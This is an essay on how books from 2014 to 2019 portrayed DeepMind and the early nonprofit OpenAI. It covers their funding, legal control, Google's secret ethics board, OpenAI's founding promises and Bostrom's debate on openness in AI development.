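# How books of 2014 to 2019 portrayed DeepMind and the nonprofit OpenAI, and what became of the ideals they described

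## The two laboratories and the books written about them

DeepMind and OpenAI are artificial intelligence laboratories whose founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. A group that included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in San Francisco in December 2015. Over the next few years, several widely read books described the laboratories, when neither had much to sell. Hassabis now leads AI research at Google, and OpenAI's main business is a for-profit company valued at about $500 billion in 2025. The founders of both laboratories made public promises in those early years, and Hassabis described DeepMind's aims and its terms with Google in one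 of the books, a 2018 collection of interviews.

### The founders and their goal

Hassabis was a child chess prodigy who designed video games professionally from the age of 16 and later took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Looking back on DeepMind's first decade in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described a "tiny start-up" in a very unfashionable field. Companies House's *Filing history for DeepMind Technologies Limited*, part of the British company register, starts on 23 September 2010, when the company was called Friars 2022 Limited. The company took the name DeepMind in November, and Hassabis replaced a Cambridge solicitor as its director in December.

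OpenAI had a grander launch. OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, as research director and Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, as chief technology officer. Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs. The other founding members were seven engineers and scientists. The donors included the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud-computing division and the Indian software company Infosys.

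Both groups wanted generality, which the AI of the time lacked. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, could play only that game. OpenAI's announcement described existing systems as impressive but narrow, and looked ahead to "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a collection of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs, treats AGI as more or less the same as "human-level AI". Ford asked the interviewees by what year they thought there was a 50 percent chance that AGI would exist. Only two would answer on the record. The inventor Ray Kurzweil picked 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks picked 2200.

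### Why a laboratory with no product needs rich backers

A gap of 171 years between two experts' guesses makes it harder to raise money. Hassabis told Ford that an ordinary start-up can show investors a product and count its users, but DeepMind had only a long research plan, which a venture capitalist without specialist training had no good way to judge. Thirty years of failed promises in AI made the pitch harder. Hassabis estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world could contribute to the work in 2009 and 2010, and DeepMind had to gather a group of them before it had anything to sell. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* that Hassabis told a London audience that "nothing was working" in 2010.

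DeepMind had a theory of how it would earn back the money it spent. Hassabis argued that if the founders could build a sufficiently general technology, hundreds of applications would follow. But the research had to come first, and someone had to fund it until those applications existed.

According to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind takes on billion-dollar debt and loses $572 million*, DeepMind lost £470.2 million in 2018, up from £302.2 million in 2017. That was more than the £400 million Google had paid for the company. DeepMind spent £398 million on staff in 2018 and took in £102.8 million of revenue, about a quarter as much. It also owed its owner £883 million and kept operating with a written assurance of financial support for at least another year.

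OpenAI's donors could not have sustained spending on that scale. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 its leaders tried to calculate how much computing power AGI might require, and concluded they would need billions of dollars a year. By October 2019 Microsoft had invested $1 billion, and Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called even that sum petty cash compared with the laboratory's ambitions.

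Both laboratories came to depend on very large technology companies. How much power a backer gets for its money depends on the legal form of the organisation it funds.

### Who can overrule whom

In an ordinary company, the directors manage the business and the shareholders choose the directors. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* normally lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares in a company incorporated in that US state remove any director, or the entire board, without giving a reason. There are exceptions, for example where directors serve staggered terms. In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* similarly lets shareholders dismiss a director by ordinary resolution (a simple majority vote), whatever agreement the company may have with that director. Directors can therefore put a mission ahead of profit only for as long as the majority shareholder tolerates it.

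A subsidiary is a company that another company controls. The British definition, in the Act's section *Meaning of "subsidiary" etc*, includes a company whose parent holds most of the votes, or is a shareholder with the right to appoint or remove most of the board. DeepMind has been a subsidiary since the sale. Companies House's *People for DeepMind Technologies Limited* records that Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman left DeepMind's legal board on 24 January 2014, along with the investors Luke Nosek and Jaan Tallinn. One of the directors appointed that day was an attorney whose address was Google's headquarters in California. Companies House's *Persons with significant control* shows that Alphabet, the holding company created in 2015 as Google's parent, held at least 75 percent of DeepMind's votes and the right to appoint or remove its directors. DeepMind Holdings took over that role in November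 2019.

Founders often give up their formal board seats when a larger company buys theirs, and Hassabis went on running the laboratory as chief executive, so the resignations are not a sign of a quarrel. The register does show that the founders did not have final authority over the company. Google's promises at the time of the sale, including the promise of an ethics board, rested on contract or goodwill and did not give the founders control of the company's legal board. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* describes the directors' duty as promoting the long-term success of the company while considering employees, customers and others, which is the standard duty of directors in any British company.

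A nonprofit has no owners to receive its profits, and its donors get no shares. OpenAI's backers had pledged donations, but on the day of its launch Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that technology giants had banded together to "invest" $1 billion. In a Delaware nonprofit, the members have the power over the board that shareholders would have in a company, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the directors are the only voting members, they choose their own successors, and no one else inside the organisation can overrule them.

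The main outside check on the board is the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Neither donors nor the public can vote out a board that they think has abandoned the mission, so accountability depends heavily on whether a public official decides to act.

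OpenAI was short of money, so in March 2019 it announced a capped-profit company, which would limit investors' returns. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence* put the limit for the first investors at 100 times their stake, with any excess going to the nonprofit. A $10 million investment could therefore return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit also kept control of the company, and this was supposed to restrict what investors could decide.

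The last form is the public benefit corporation, which Delaware has allowed since 2013. It is a for-profit company whose directors, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty is hard to enforce. The stated benefit does not give directors a duty to members of the public. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). A decision satisfies the duty if the directors were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it.

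A Delaware court first ruled on these duties in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a financing that would raise two investors' stake in a company from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated it. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to seek only the best price for shareholders, as directors selling control of an ordinary company must. The ruling leaves a board free to turn down money for the sake of its mission, but a board that cares mostly about money has nearly as much freedom, provided that its process is sound. Shareholders also still elect and remove directors unless the charter says otherwise.

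Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit initially held 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27 percent. Under the company's charter, however, only the nonprofit can appoint and replace directors. Its control comes mainly from these special voting rights rather than from the public benefit form.

### The books beside the events

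Ford's book of interviews gave readers before 2020 Hassabis's own explanation of DeepMind and its sale. Two other widely read books of the period were the journalist Ashlee Vance's biography *Elon Musk* (2015) and the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a useful comparison because it tells Hassabis's story after the outcome of many of these arrangements had become clear.

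| Date | The laboratories | The books |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | DeepMind's incorporation | |
| January 2014 | Google's purchase of DeepMind | |
| May 2015 | | Vance, *Elon Musk* |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's launch as a nonprofit | |
| 2016 | AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol | |
| August 2017 | | Tegmark, *Life 3.0* |
| February to August 2018 | | Ford's conversations, including the one with Hassabis |
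| November 2018 | | Ford, *Architects of Intelligence* |
| March 2019 | OpenAI's capped-profit company | |
| December 2019 | Suleyman's departure from DeepMind for Google | |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's public benefit corporation | |
| March 2026 | | Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* |

The dates limit what readers could have learned from the three early books. Vance's biography came out sixteen months after the sale of DeepMind but seven months before OpenAI existed, so it could not have portrayed OpenAI. When Tegmark's book appeared, OpenAI was twenty months old and had only ever been a nonprofit. Ford finished interviewing in August 2018, seven months before OpenAI announced a company that investors could buy into. None of them could have described the commercial OpenAI. But Google already owned DeepMind when all three books came out, and anyone could look up DeepMind's directors in a public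 register.

An idealistic portrayal, as the term is used here, describes a laboratory as led by public-spirited scientists who put their mission ahead of profit. Because this is a claim about motives and priorities, it is compatible with alarm about the technology. In his introduction, Ford assures readers that they will find every interviewee "deeply committed" to making the technology benefit humanity, but he also warns of rising inequality, possible mass unemployment, autonomous weapons, and a superintelligent machine that might escape human control. A reader could finish the introduction thinking well of the scientists but worried about the technology. That reader would have less reason to worry about whether well-meaning scientists would keep the power to act on their intentions, which depends more on owners and votes than on character.

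The evidence behind the portrayals also varies a good deal. Nearly all of Ford's interviews lasted at least an hour. The publisher's team edited the transcripts, and each interviewee could then revise and expand the text. Ford took this as a guarantee of accuracy, and the printed words probably are what Hassabis wanted to tell the public in 2018, but they are much weaker evidence of what Google intended to do. Seven of the 23 interviewees had past or present ties to Google or Alphabet.

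Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and spoke to about 100 other people, including critics such as Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis. At the London event that Ahmed reported, someone asked whether the world could trust Hassabis with AGI. Mallaby replied that Hassabis's values were good and that his main motive was scientific discovery. This is better evidence about Hassabis's character than Ford's readers had, but it is still the judgment of a biographer who had spent a long time with him.

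## Google buys DeepMind and promises an ethics board, 2014 to 2017

Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million that DeepMind raised. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a Thiel-funded conference in San Francisco about machines overtaking human intelligence. He had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and his real aim was to get one minute with Thiel, according to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a magazine investigation that drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous.

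Musk invested in DeepMind after he met Hassabis at a conference in 2012. According to *The control key*, a magazine article about Musk and AI, Hassabis later visited the SpaceX rocket factory, where Musk explained that settlers on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ended civilization on Earth. Hassabis told Musk to add artificial intelligence to the list of threats. Musk thought in silence for almost a minute, then put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor its work.

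The two investors had nearly opposite worries. Thiel had said in 2009 that the main worry was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. Musk feared what would happen once it arrived.

The Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman* lists the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing and the American investor David Bonderman among DeepMind's other backers. By the time of the sale, DeepMind had raised more than $50 million, according to a source cited by TheDomains (2014). Hodson argues that Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. That may well be right about 2013, but $50 million was then about £30 million, roughly a tenth of what DeepMind lost in 2017 alone. Games might have kept a small laboratory going, but it is much harder to see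 how they would have paid for the staff and computing power that DeepMind used under Google.

### Three would-be buyers

Musk may have helped bring Google in. A few weeks after the conversation at the factory, he described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive and a friend of more than ten years. The two men disagreed badly about AI. At his birthday party in 2013, Musk argued that without safeguards AI systems might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence and even consciousness, since that would only be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favor of their own species. *The control key* tells the story largely from Musk's side. Still, if Page held anything like this view, DeepMind's founders had a good reason to want safeguards written into a sale.

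Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. Musk learned of the planned sale at the end of the year and tried to stop it with the help of Luke Nosek, a DeepMind director. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* described both Thiel's fund and a trust led by Musk as small investors, which may be why Musk could not block the sale. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, describes Musk as one of three bidders, alongside Google's founders and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook.

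Facebook came closer to buying DeepMind. The technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had been in serious talks late in 2013 and that nobody could explain why the talks had failed. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) repeated a Forbes report that Facebook had failed to buy the company in December 2012. The later date looks more reliable because The Information's sources knew about the negotiations.

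The founders left DeepMind's legal board on Friday 24 January, and news of Google's purchase broke that Sunday. Google confirmed it when the technology site Re/code asked, but would not give a price. Re/code's sources said that Page had led the deal himself and that Google mainly wanted DeepMind's people, according to *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014).

Published prices for DeepMind ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Re/code reported $400 million, AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million, and The Information reported more than $500 million. The Guardian first reported $400 million, or £242 million, then corrected the figure within a day to £400 million, or $650 million. City AM also reported £400 million. The two figures that later accounts quote most often, £400 million and $650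 million, are the same price in different currencies. Some of the lower figures may have come from mistaking pounds for dollars, though that is only a guess. Hodson gives $600 million, while the Spectator and Suleyman's biography at the Berggruen Institute give $650 million.

The price was high for a company without a product. DeepMind's best-known result was a program that had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. An Ars Technica report excerpted on the blog Afflictor put DeepMind's staff at 50 to 75, which means Google paid between £5 million and £8 million per employee. Hodson reports that early investors made a 5,000 percent return. On Thiel's £1.4 million, that would be about £70 million.

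### The conditions of the sale

According to later accounts, DeepMind secured four conditions: an ethics board, a ban on military use, a base in London and control over its own research. Only some of these were public in 2014.

City AM reported in January 2014 that DeepMind would stay in London after the deal, but did not say that anyone had demanded this. Hodson's article made clear five years later that Hassabis had always insisted on it.

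DeepMind's control over its research agenda became public knowledge only much later. According to Hodson, Hassabis had negotiated for DeepMind to operate as a separate entity, with Google's cash and computers but without losing control. The Spectator's review says, more loosely, that Hassabis could pursue more or less whatever he liked. Early news had suggested that Google would direct the work more closely. City AM reported that DeepMind would answer to Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, under the ultimate oversight of Alan Eustace, who ran search. Sterling, in *DeepMind Buy Another Google “Moonshot” Of Sorts*, also expected the team to work with Google's search group, though not exclusively. A reader in 2014 could reasonably have concluded that Google had bought a team to improve its products. Hodson thought in 2019 that Google had not interfered much so far, so the condition seems to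 have held for at least five years, whatever its legal force.

The ban on military use became public in 2015, when the journalist Amir Mizroch reported in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* that Google could not allow any of DeepMind's AI work to be used for military or intelligence purposes. The news would have been welcome a year earlier, because Google had bought several robotics companies in 2013, the last of which, Boston Dynamics, held contracts with the US military when Google bought it that December. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) describes the pledge as covering "military or weapons purposes" and reports that it has ended.

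The difference in wording matters because a ban on intelligence work would stop a spy agency from using DeepMind's image recognition to sort through surveillance footage, but a ban on weapons might not. In Mizroch's version, the ban also covered only DeepMind's work, so Google could still sell military AI developed elsewhere in the company. Neither company had published the clause, so the ban's exact scope could not be confirmed.

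The ethics board was the only condition that the public both knew about and recognised as a condition at the time. Hodson described it in the most detail, in 2019. According to a person familiar with the transaction, Google and DeepMind signed a contract in the year before the sale called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. A second source said that all three founders sat on the board. The first source called the arrangement solid legal backing, not a cosmetic concession. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

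This account is plausible, but it relies on anonymous sources, at least one of whom wanted readers to think well of the agreement. The contract would also have been hard to enforce if the two companies were the only parties to it, because after the sale DeepMind could act against Google only through directors whom Google could remove. The founders would have been in a stronger position if they had signed as individuals with their own right to sue.

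The founders could get terms like these before the sale because they had other offers. Afterwards, their bargaining power came mainly from the staff. Hodson reports that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and the mission than to Google, and Facebook or Apple would gladly have hired them if they had left. Google therefore had a commercial reason to keep Hassabis happy even where no contract required it, but this would protect the mission only as long as the staff cared about it and Google needed them.

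### A leak instead of an announcement

The Information first reported on 26 January 2014, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to ensure that nobody abused the technology. Other outlets repeated this. When the Guardian sought details the next day, Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind but declined to clarify the terms. So the public never had a promise in Google's own words to compare with what Google later did.

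Without an official text, accounts of the board's power seemed to grow as the story spread. A board meant to prevent abuse could be a group of advisers, but Ars Technica reported that this one would have the authority to determine how Google was allowed to use AI research, and that DeepMind had insisted on it before agreeing to sell. Readers of that report would have expected a small committee that could veto how one of the largest companies in the world used AI research.

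Some researchers thought the board was premature. One machine-learning specialist told Re/code that it seemed self-aggrandizing and that the field was nowhere near needing to worry about ethics. The objection was reasonable for concerns about superhuman machines, since DeepMind's best program played the video game Breakout. It was much weaker for ordinary uses of AI. The philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) pointed out in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, published the week after the sale, that AI was already helping to control aircraft, stock markets, searches and surveillance.

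Lin and Selinger asked what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction. The second possibility was a serious one, since Legg had called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* reported his remark at the time. It also reported that the writer James Barrat hoped the board would make rules on when a system may physically harm people, on psychological manipulation and on the concentration of excessive power.

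Lin and Selinger also saw a reason for companies to avoid ethics boards. A company that looks into matters beyond its legal duties may find problems, and if someone sues, it can no longer plausibly deny having known about them. By their argument, Google took on some risk when it agreed to a board, and any company that has agreed to one has a strong reason to keep the board's findings private.

Lin told Re/code, in a comment reproduced in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, that an ethics board should merely raise issues that the designers of AI tools might not have considered. Such a board would be advisory, and could be useful without any power to stop Google. Barrat wanted the board to make rules, and Ars Technica had described it as having control over deployment. Nobody outside Google and DeepMind could tell which description was right.

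### What the founders would say, 2014 to 2017

Hassabis confirmed the board's existence later in 2014 in an MIT Technology Review profile, which 9to5Google quoted in *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. The board was apparently still unfinished, since the profile described him as setting it up. He said people at Google needed to be "cognizant of" the dangers of advanced AI, and laughed that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, on "the first rungs of the ladder".

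By mid-2015 journalists and academics had repeatedly asked for details of the board. After a machine-learning event in London, Mizroch asked Suleyman who its members were, how Google had chosen them, how the board would work and what powers it would have. Suleyman would not comment, but promised, "We will make it public in due course." A Google spokeswoman declined to comment officially. According to Sam Shead (2019), Suleyman also told a conference at Bloomberg's London offices that year that the names would be made public.

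Mizroch then asked why the board was secret. Suleyman answered, "That's what I said to Larry", meaning Page. He added that he completely agreed and that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". This unusually frank reply suggests that at least one founder had argued inside the company for openness without success.

At the same event, Suleyman complained about talk of killer machines. He said DeepMind saw existential risk as "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues", and that people would control AI as they control washing machines and tractors. Google was assembling academics, lawyers, economists and philosophers to work on ethics, but so far had three or four people on it, compared with about 140 researchers at DeepMind.

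In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, which weakened the excuse that DeepMind's programs only played Atari. That month, Business Insider called the ethics board one of the biggest mysteries in tech and reported that both Google and DeepMind refused to reveal its members (Shead, 2016).

In December 2016 Suleyman told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that the board was still operating as an internal body that oversaw some of DeepMind's efforts. It would focus on fully general learning systems, he said, which were so far off that the risks the board had first considered were "decades and decades" away. Shead reports that DeepMind was setting up other mechanisms for nearer-term problems. Nature World News (2016) noted that the members' names were still unpublished a year after Suleyman had said he wanted to release them, and that he had called the board just "one component of the whole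 apparatus".

These remarks fit the agreement that Hodson later described, in which the board's power applied to AGI. They also show how misleading the reports of January 2014 had been, which said a board would decide how Google could use AI research. If both Suleyman and Hodson's source were right, the board's main authority covered a technology that did not exist yet. It could do what was promised for years without refusing Google anything, while Google went on putting machine learning into search and photographs.

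There is also little sign that the ethics board did any work. Later accounts describe a single meeting, held in private. Hassabis and Suleyman, the two people who had confirmed the board in public, had also asked for it. Google's spokespeople never confirmed it, and their silence lasted beyond 2017. In March 2019 Shead, in *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council*, still described the board as "shrouded in mystery".

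### How outsiders could have checked the promise

To check an ethics board, an outsider would need to know at least who belongs to it, what it can decide, what it has discussed and whether it may speak without the company's permission. Suleyman promised to name the members but did not. He refused to discuss the board's powers in 2015 and gave only a rough idea of its scope in 2016. Google and DeepMind never publicly offered information about what the board had discussed or whether it could speak without permission.

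People need the members' names to judge whether they are independent. If Hodson's source was right that all three founders sat on the board, they were helping to review their own laboratory. Their presence made some sense as a defense against Google, since they were the people most likely to resist misuse of their work, but it gave much less protection against their own mistakes about what is safe. Without the full list, the public couldn't weigh that benefit against that risk.

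Known members can also resign in protest. Schuett (2023), in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, recounts how nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones. The public could see from their departure that something was wrong, but nobody outside the company would have noticed if the board had been secret.

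The value of a board's approval would depend on its powers. Lin's advisory body could warn Google that a product was dangerous, but Google could still launch it. The panel in Hodson's account could prevent Google from controlling AGI, but only after someone decided that a particular system counted as AGI. If Google could make that decision, it could avoid the board by calling a very capable system something else. A published charter would have had to define the threshold for AGI and specify who decided whether a system met it.

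Minutes would have shown whether the board met and which questions it took up. A full record of discussions about unreleased research might have helped competitors, but publishing the dates of meetings, the general subjects and the number of projects the board had stopped or changed would have done almost no harm to DeepMind's research. If the members had also had a right to publish, they could have warned the public when Google ignored them. Without that right, an advisory board depends entirely on the company it advises to report any disagreement.

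In 2014, the year it bought DeepMind, Google also set up a public advisory council on the "right to be forgotten", the European rule that lets people ask search engines to remove some results about them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google’s Advisory Council* (2014) announced in July that Floridi, an Oxford philosopher, had joined, and Mizroch observed that the council's membership was public and its meetings were open. The council was hardly independent, because Google's chairman and its chief legal officer led it, but people could attend the meetings and criticise what they heard.

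The comparison is not quite fair to Google. The right to be forgotten was a public legal dispute, and the council could debate it without revealing any research. Publicity can also destroy a board. In 2019 Google named an outside council on AI ethics. According to Schuett, this second council met strong resistance over some of its members, and Google shut it down a week after announcing it. Fear of a similar dispute could explain why Google kept the DeepMind board's membership secret, but not why it wouldn't describe the board's powers, which it could have done without naming anyone.

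## OpenAI is founded as an open research nonprofit, 2015 to 2018

Google never published the terms it agreed with DeepMind's founders, but OpenAI's founders stated most of their aims in public documents. Outsiders can therefore compare what OpenAI's founders promised with what the law required of them. They registered the nonprofit in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before they announced it. In September 2016 they asked the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to exempt it from income tax, and the IRS agreed in November. The founding papers come from OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed to register as a charity in California.

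### The founding promises

The announcement set out a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a Delaware corporation, made part of this legally binding. OpenAI could not issue shares or use its income or assets for the private benefit of directors, officers or anyone else. If it closed, any assets left after paying its debts had to go to another charity or to government. OpenAI could still sell products or services under these rules.

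According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the IRS in its tax application that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities and no plan "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". OpenAI could change these plans, so they were weaker than a duty. Whether it could do without a financial return also depended on whether donors would keep funding it, which no legal document could guarantee.

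The promise to publish was looser. The announcement said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code. The certificate committed the nonprofit to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which required only an effort and let the directors decide when to make it. OpenAI's firmest statement was in its tax application to the IRS, where it said it intended to make its research freely available to the public "on a nondiscriminatory basis". This was still only an intention, but it deserves more weight than a line in a blog post because OpenAI stated it to an agency that was deciding whether to grant a tax exemption.

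OpenAI promised in its announcement that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". Patent offices publish patents anyway, so the promise only meant something if OpenAI would let others use its inventions, presumably for free. The announcement did not specify the terms. The certificate doesn't mention patents, so the promise was a public statement of intent with no legal duty behind it.

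OpenAI's promise to benefit everyone had the strongest legal basis of its promises but was also the vaguest. Its certificate of incorporation stated that the resulting technology "will benefit the public" and irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to its charitable purposes. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written much later to oppose a restructuring of OpenAI, argued that an act contrary to the certificate would be beyond the corporation's legal powers. But an attorney general who tried to enforce the purpose would have to show that a decision failed to benefit the public, which would be hard because almost any AI product benefits someone. OpenAI also had a larger ambition, to become an institution that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", but it presented this only as a hope, with the words "We're hoping to grow".

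Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the announcement on the day of the launch, when it said that OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website has "as possible", without "safely". Readers today therefore see a less conditional promise to spread the technology than the founders originally made.

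The directors had the final say on what all these words meant. The certificate provided for no members, but the bylaws of January 2016 made the directors the members and gave them the exclusive right to elect and remove one another. The registration form of August 2017 lists three directors: Musk, Altman and OpenAI's president, Christopher Clark. It does not list Sutskever or Brockman, whom the announcement had presented as the leaders of the research. If the form was accurate, Musk and Altman together could outvote Clark, and none of the well-known scientists had a vote.

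### The billion dollars

The announcement said the funders had "committed $1 billion", but not how much each had committed or when the money was due. The figure was Musk's idea. In the post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and that Musk had told them by email to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". Musk promised to cover whatever the others did not provide.

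Civic Intelligence, a website that compiles nonprofits' tax filings, gives these totals for the first three years:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million |

That makes about $97 million of revenue in three years. Another $31.9 million in 2019 brought the total to about $129 million, or 13 percent of the announced sum. OpenAI's later account of its donations suggests a similar total. One donor, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, gave OpenAI its largest grant up to that time, according to the online critique *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*.

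The gap does not by itself prove a broken promise. OpenAI had said it expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of the billion in the next few years, and by the end of 2018 it had spent about 9 percent. But a reader of the announcement would have assumed the rest was available when needed, and the filings suggest it was not. OpenAI spent more than it took in during 2018 and ended the year with net assets of $2.2 million. At 2018's rate of spending, that was enough for about two weeks, while a billion dollars would have lasted more than 19 years.

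How much Musk gave is still uncertain. He said for years that it was $100 million, then told CNBC that it was about $50 million. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that the technology site TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million definitively to Musk. His foundation had given $10 million of that to another nonprofit associated with Altman, which then gave OpenAI the same amount. Donations made this way are hard to trace, so $15 million is best read as a minimum. Even the largest of these figures is a tenth of what Musk had offered to guarantee.

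### How the press described the founders

Early coverage attributed the founders' motives to fear for humanity and generosity, much as the founders had. MIT Technology Review used the phrase "kinder AI" in its headline. Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) explained that the founders wanted a nonprofit among the organisations researching AI, and repeated Musk's view that AI was arguably the "biggest existential threat to mankind".

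Some reports also made the promises firmer than they were. On the day of the launch, Higginbotham wrote in Fortune (2015) that any advances "will be made publicly available", although OpenAI had only said it would encourage its researchers to publish. The same story later mentioned "the $1 billion donated", when the money had only been committed. These were small errors, but together they made OpenAI look more open and better funded than its own announcement did.

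OpenAI publicly qualified its promises within months. Wired profiled the organization in 2016, and a later summary of the profile by dot.LA, a technology news site, reported that Brockman did not plan to make everything open source. He also allowed that OpenAI might change tactics in the long term and patent some of its work, which came close to withdrawing the promise on patents.

### The argument for openness and the argument against

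Musk explained the reasoning behind OpenAI to the journalist Steven Levy in 2015. He said the best defense against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no individual or small group could have a superpower that others lacked. This assumes the main danger is monopoly. If one company makes the decisive discovery and keeps it secret, everyone else depends on that company's good intentions, and Musk had fallen out with Google's Larry Page over whether those intentions were good. Making the discovery public would let other people build comparable systems and use them to resist anyone who abuses theirs.

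Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose work on superintelligence had influenced the debate about AI risk, examined this argument at length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thanked DeepMind's three founders, among others, for comments on the paper. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He agreed with Musk that this would make it less likely that a small group could monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He also thought openness was probably good in the near term, since sharing software costs little and lets more people use it.

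Bostrom's objection concerned the last stage of development. When everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front, which makes it hard for anyone to slow down. He imagined a team that has finished an advanced system but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. A team with a long lead can take the six months, but a team in a close race would lose its place to someone less careful. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A team in a close race faces the same problem if safety reduces performance, for example if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

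Musk would presumably reply that many AI systems can keep one another in check. Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt this. The systems might all share a flaw if their builders had copied the same public code. Some technologies may also favor attack over defense. If it becomes cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism but very expensive to protect against one, each additional person who can make one adds to the danger, even if many well-meaning people can make one too.

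Much then depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, which nobody knew in 2017, when the paper came out in a journal. It also depends on what is scarce, since people who are given the code may still lack the machines to run it. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) published a July 2017 email in which Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI research group had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that researchers use to train AI systems. OpenAI had 600. If computing power was the bottleneck, sharing every discovery would have helped Google more than almost anyone. Bostrom also saw the opposite possibility. If only one clever idea was missing, openness might let a small group combine it with public knowledge and get ahead of everybody.

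Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that the AI safety community was divided over openness, and that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI. She asked which aspects of the research should be open and which closed. Bostrom argued that developers should be open about safety methods, goals and governance, where openness builds trust and lets outsiders find mistakes, but more careful with code and algorithms as AI became more powerful.

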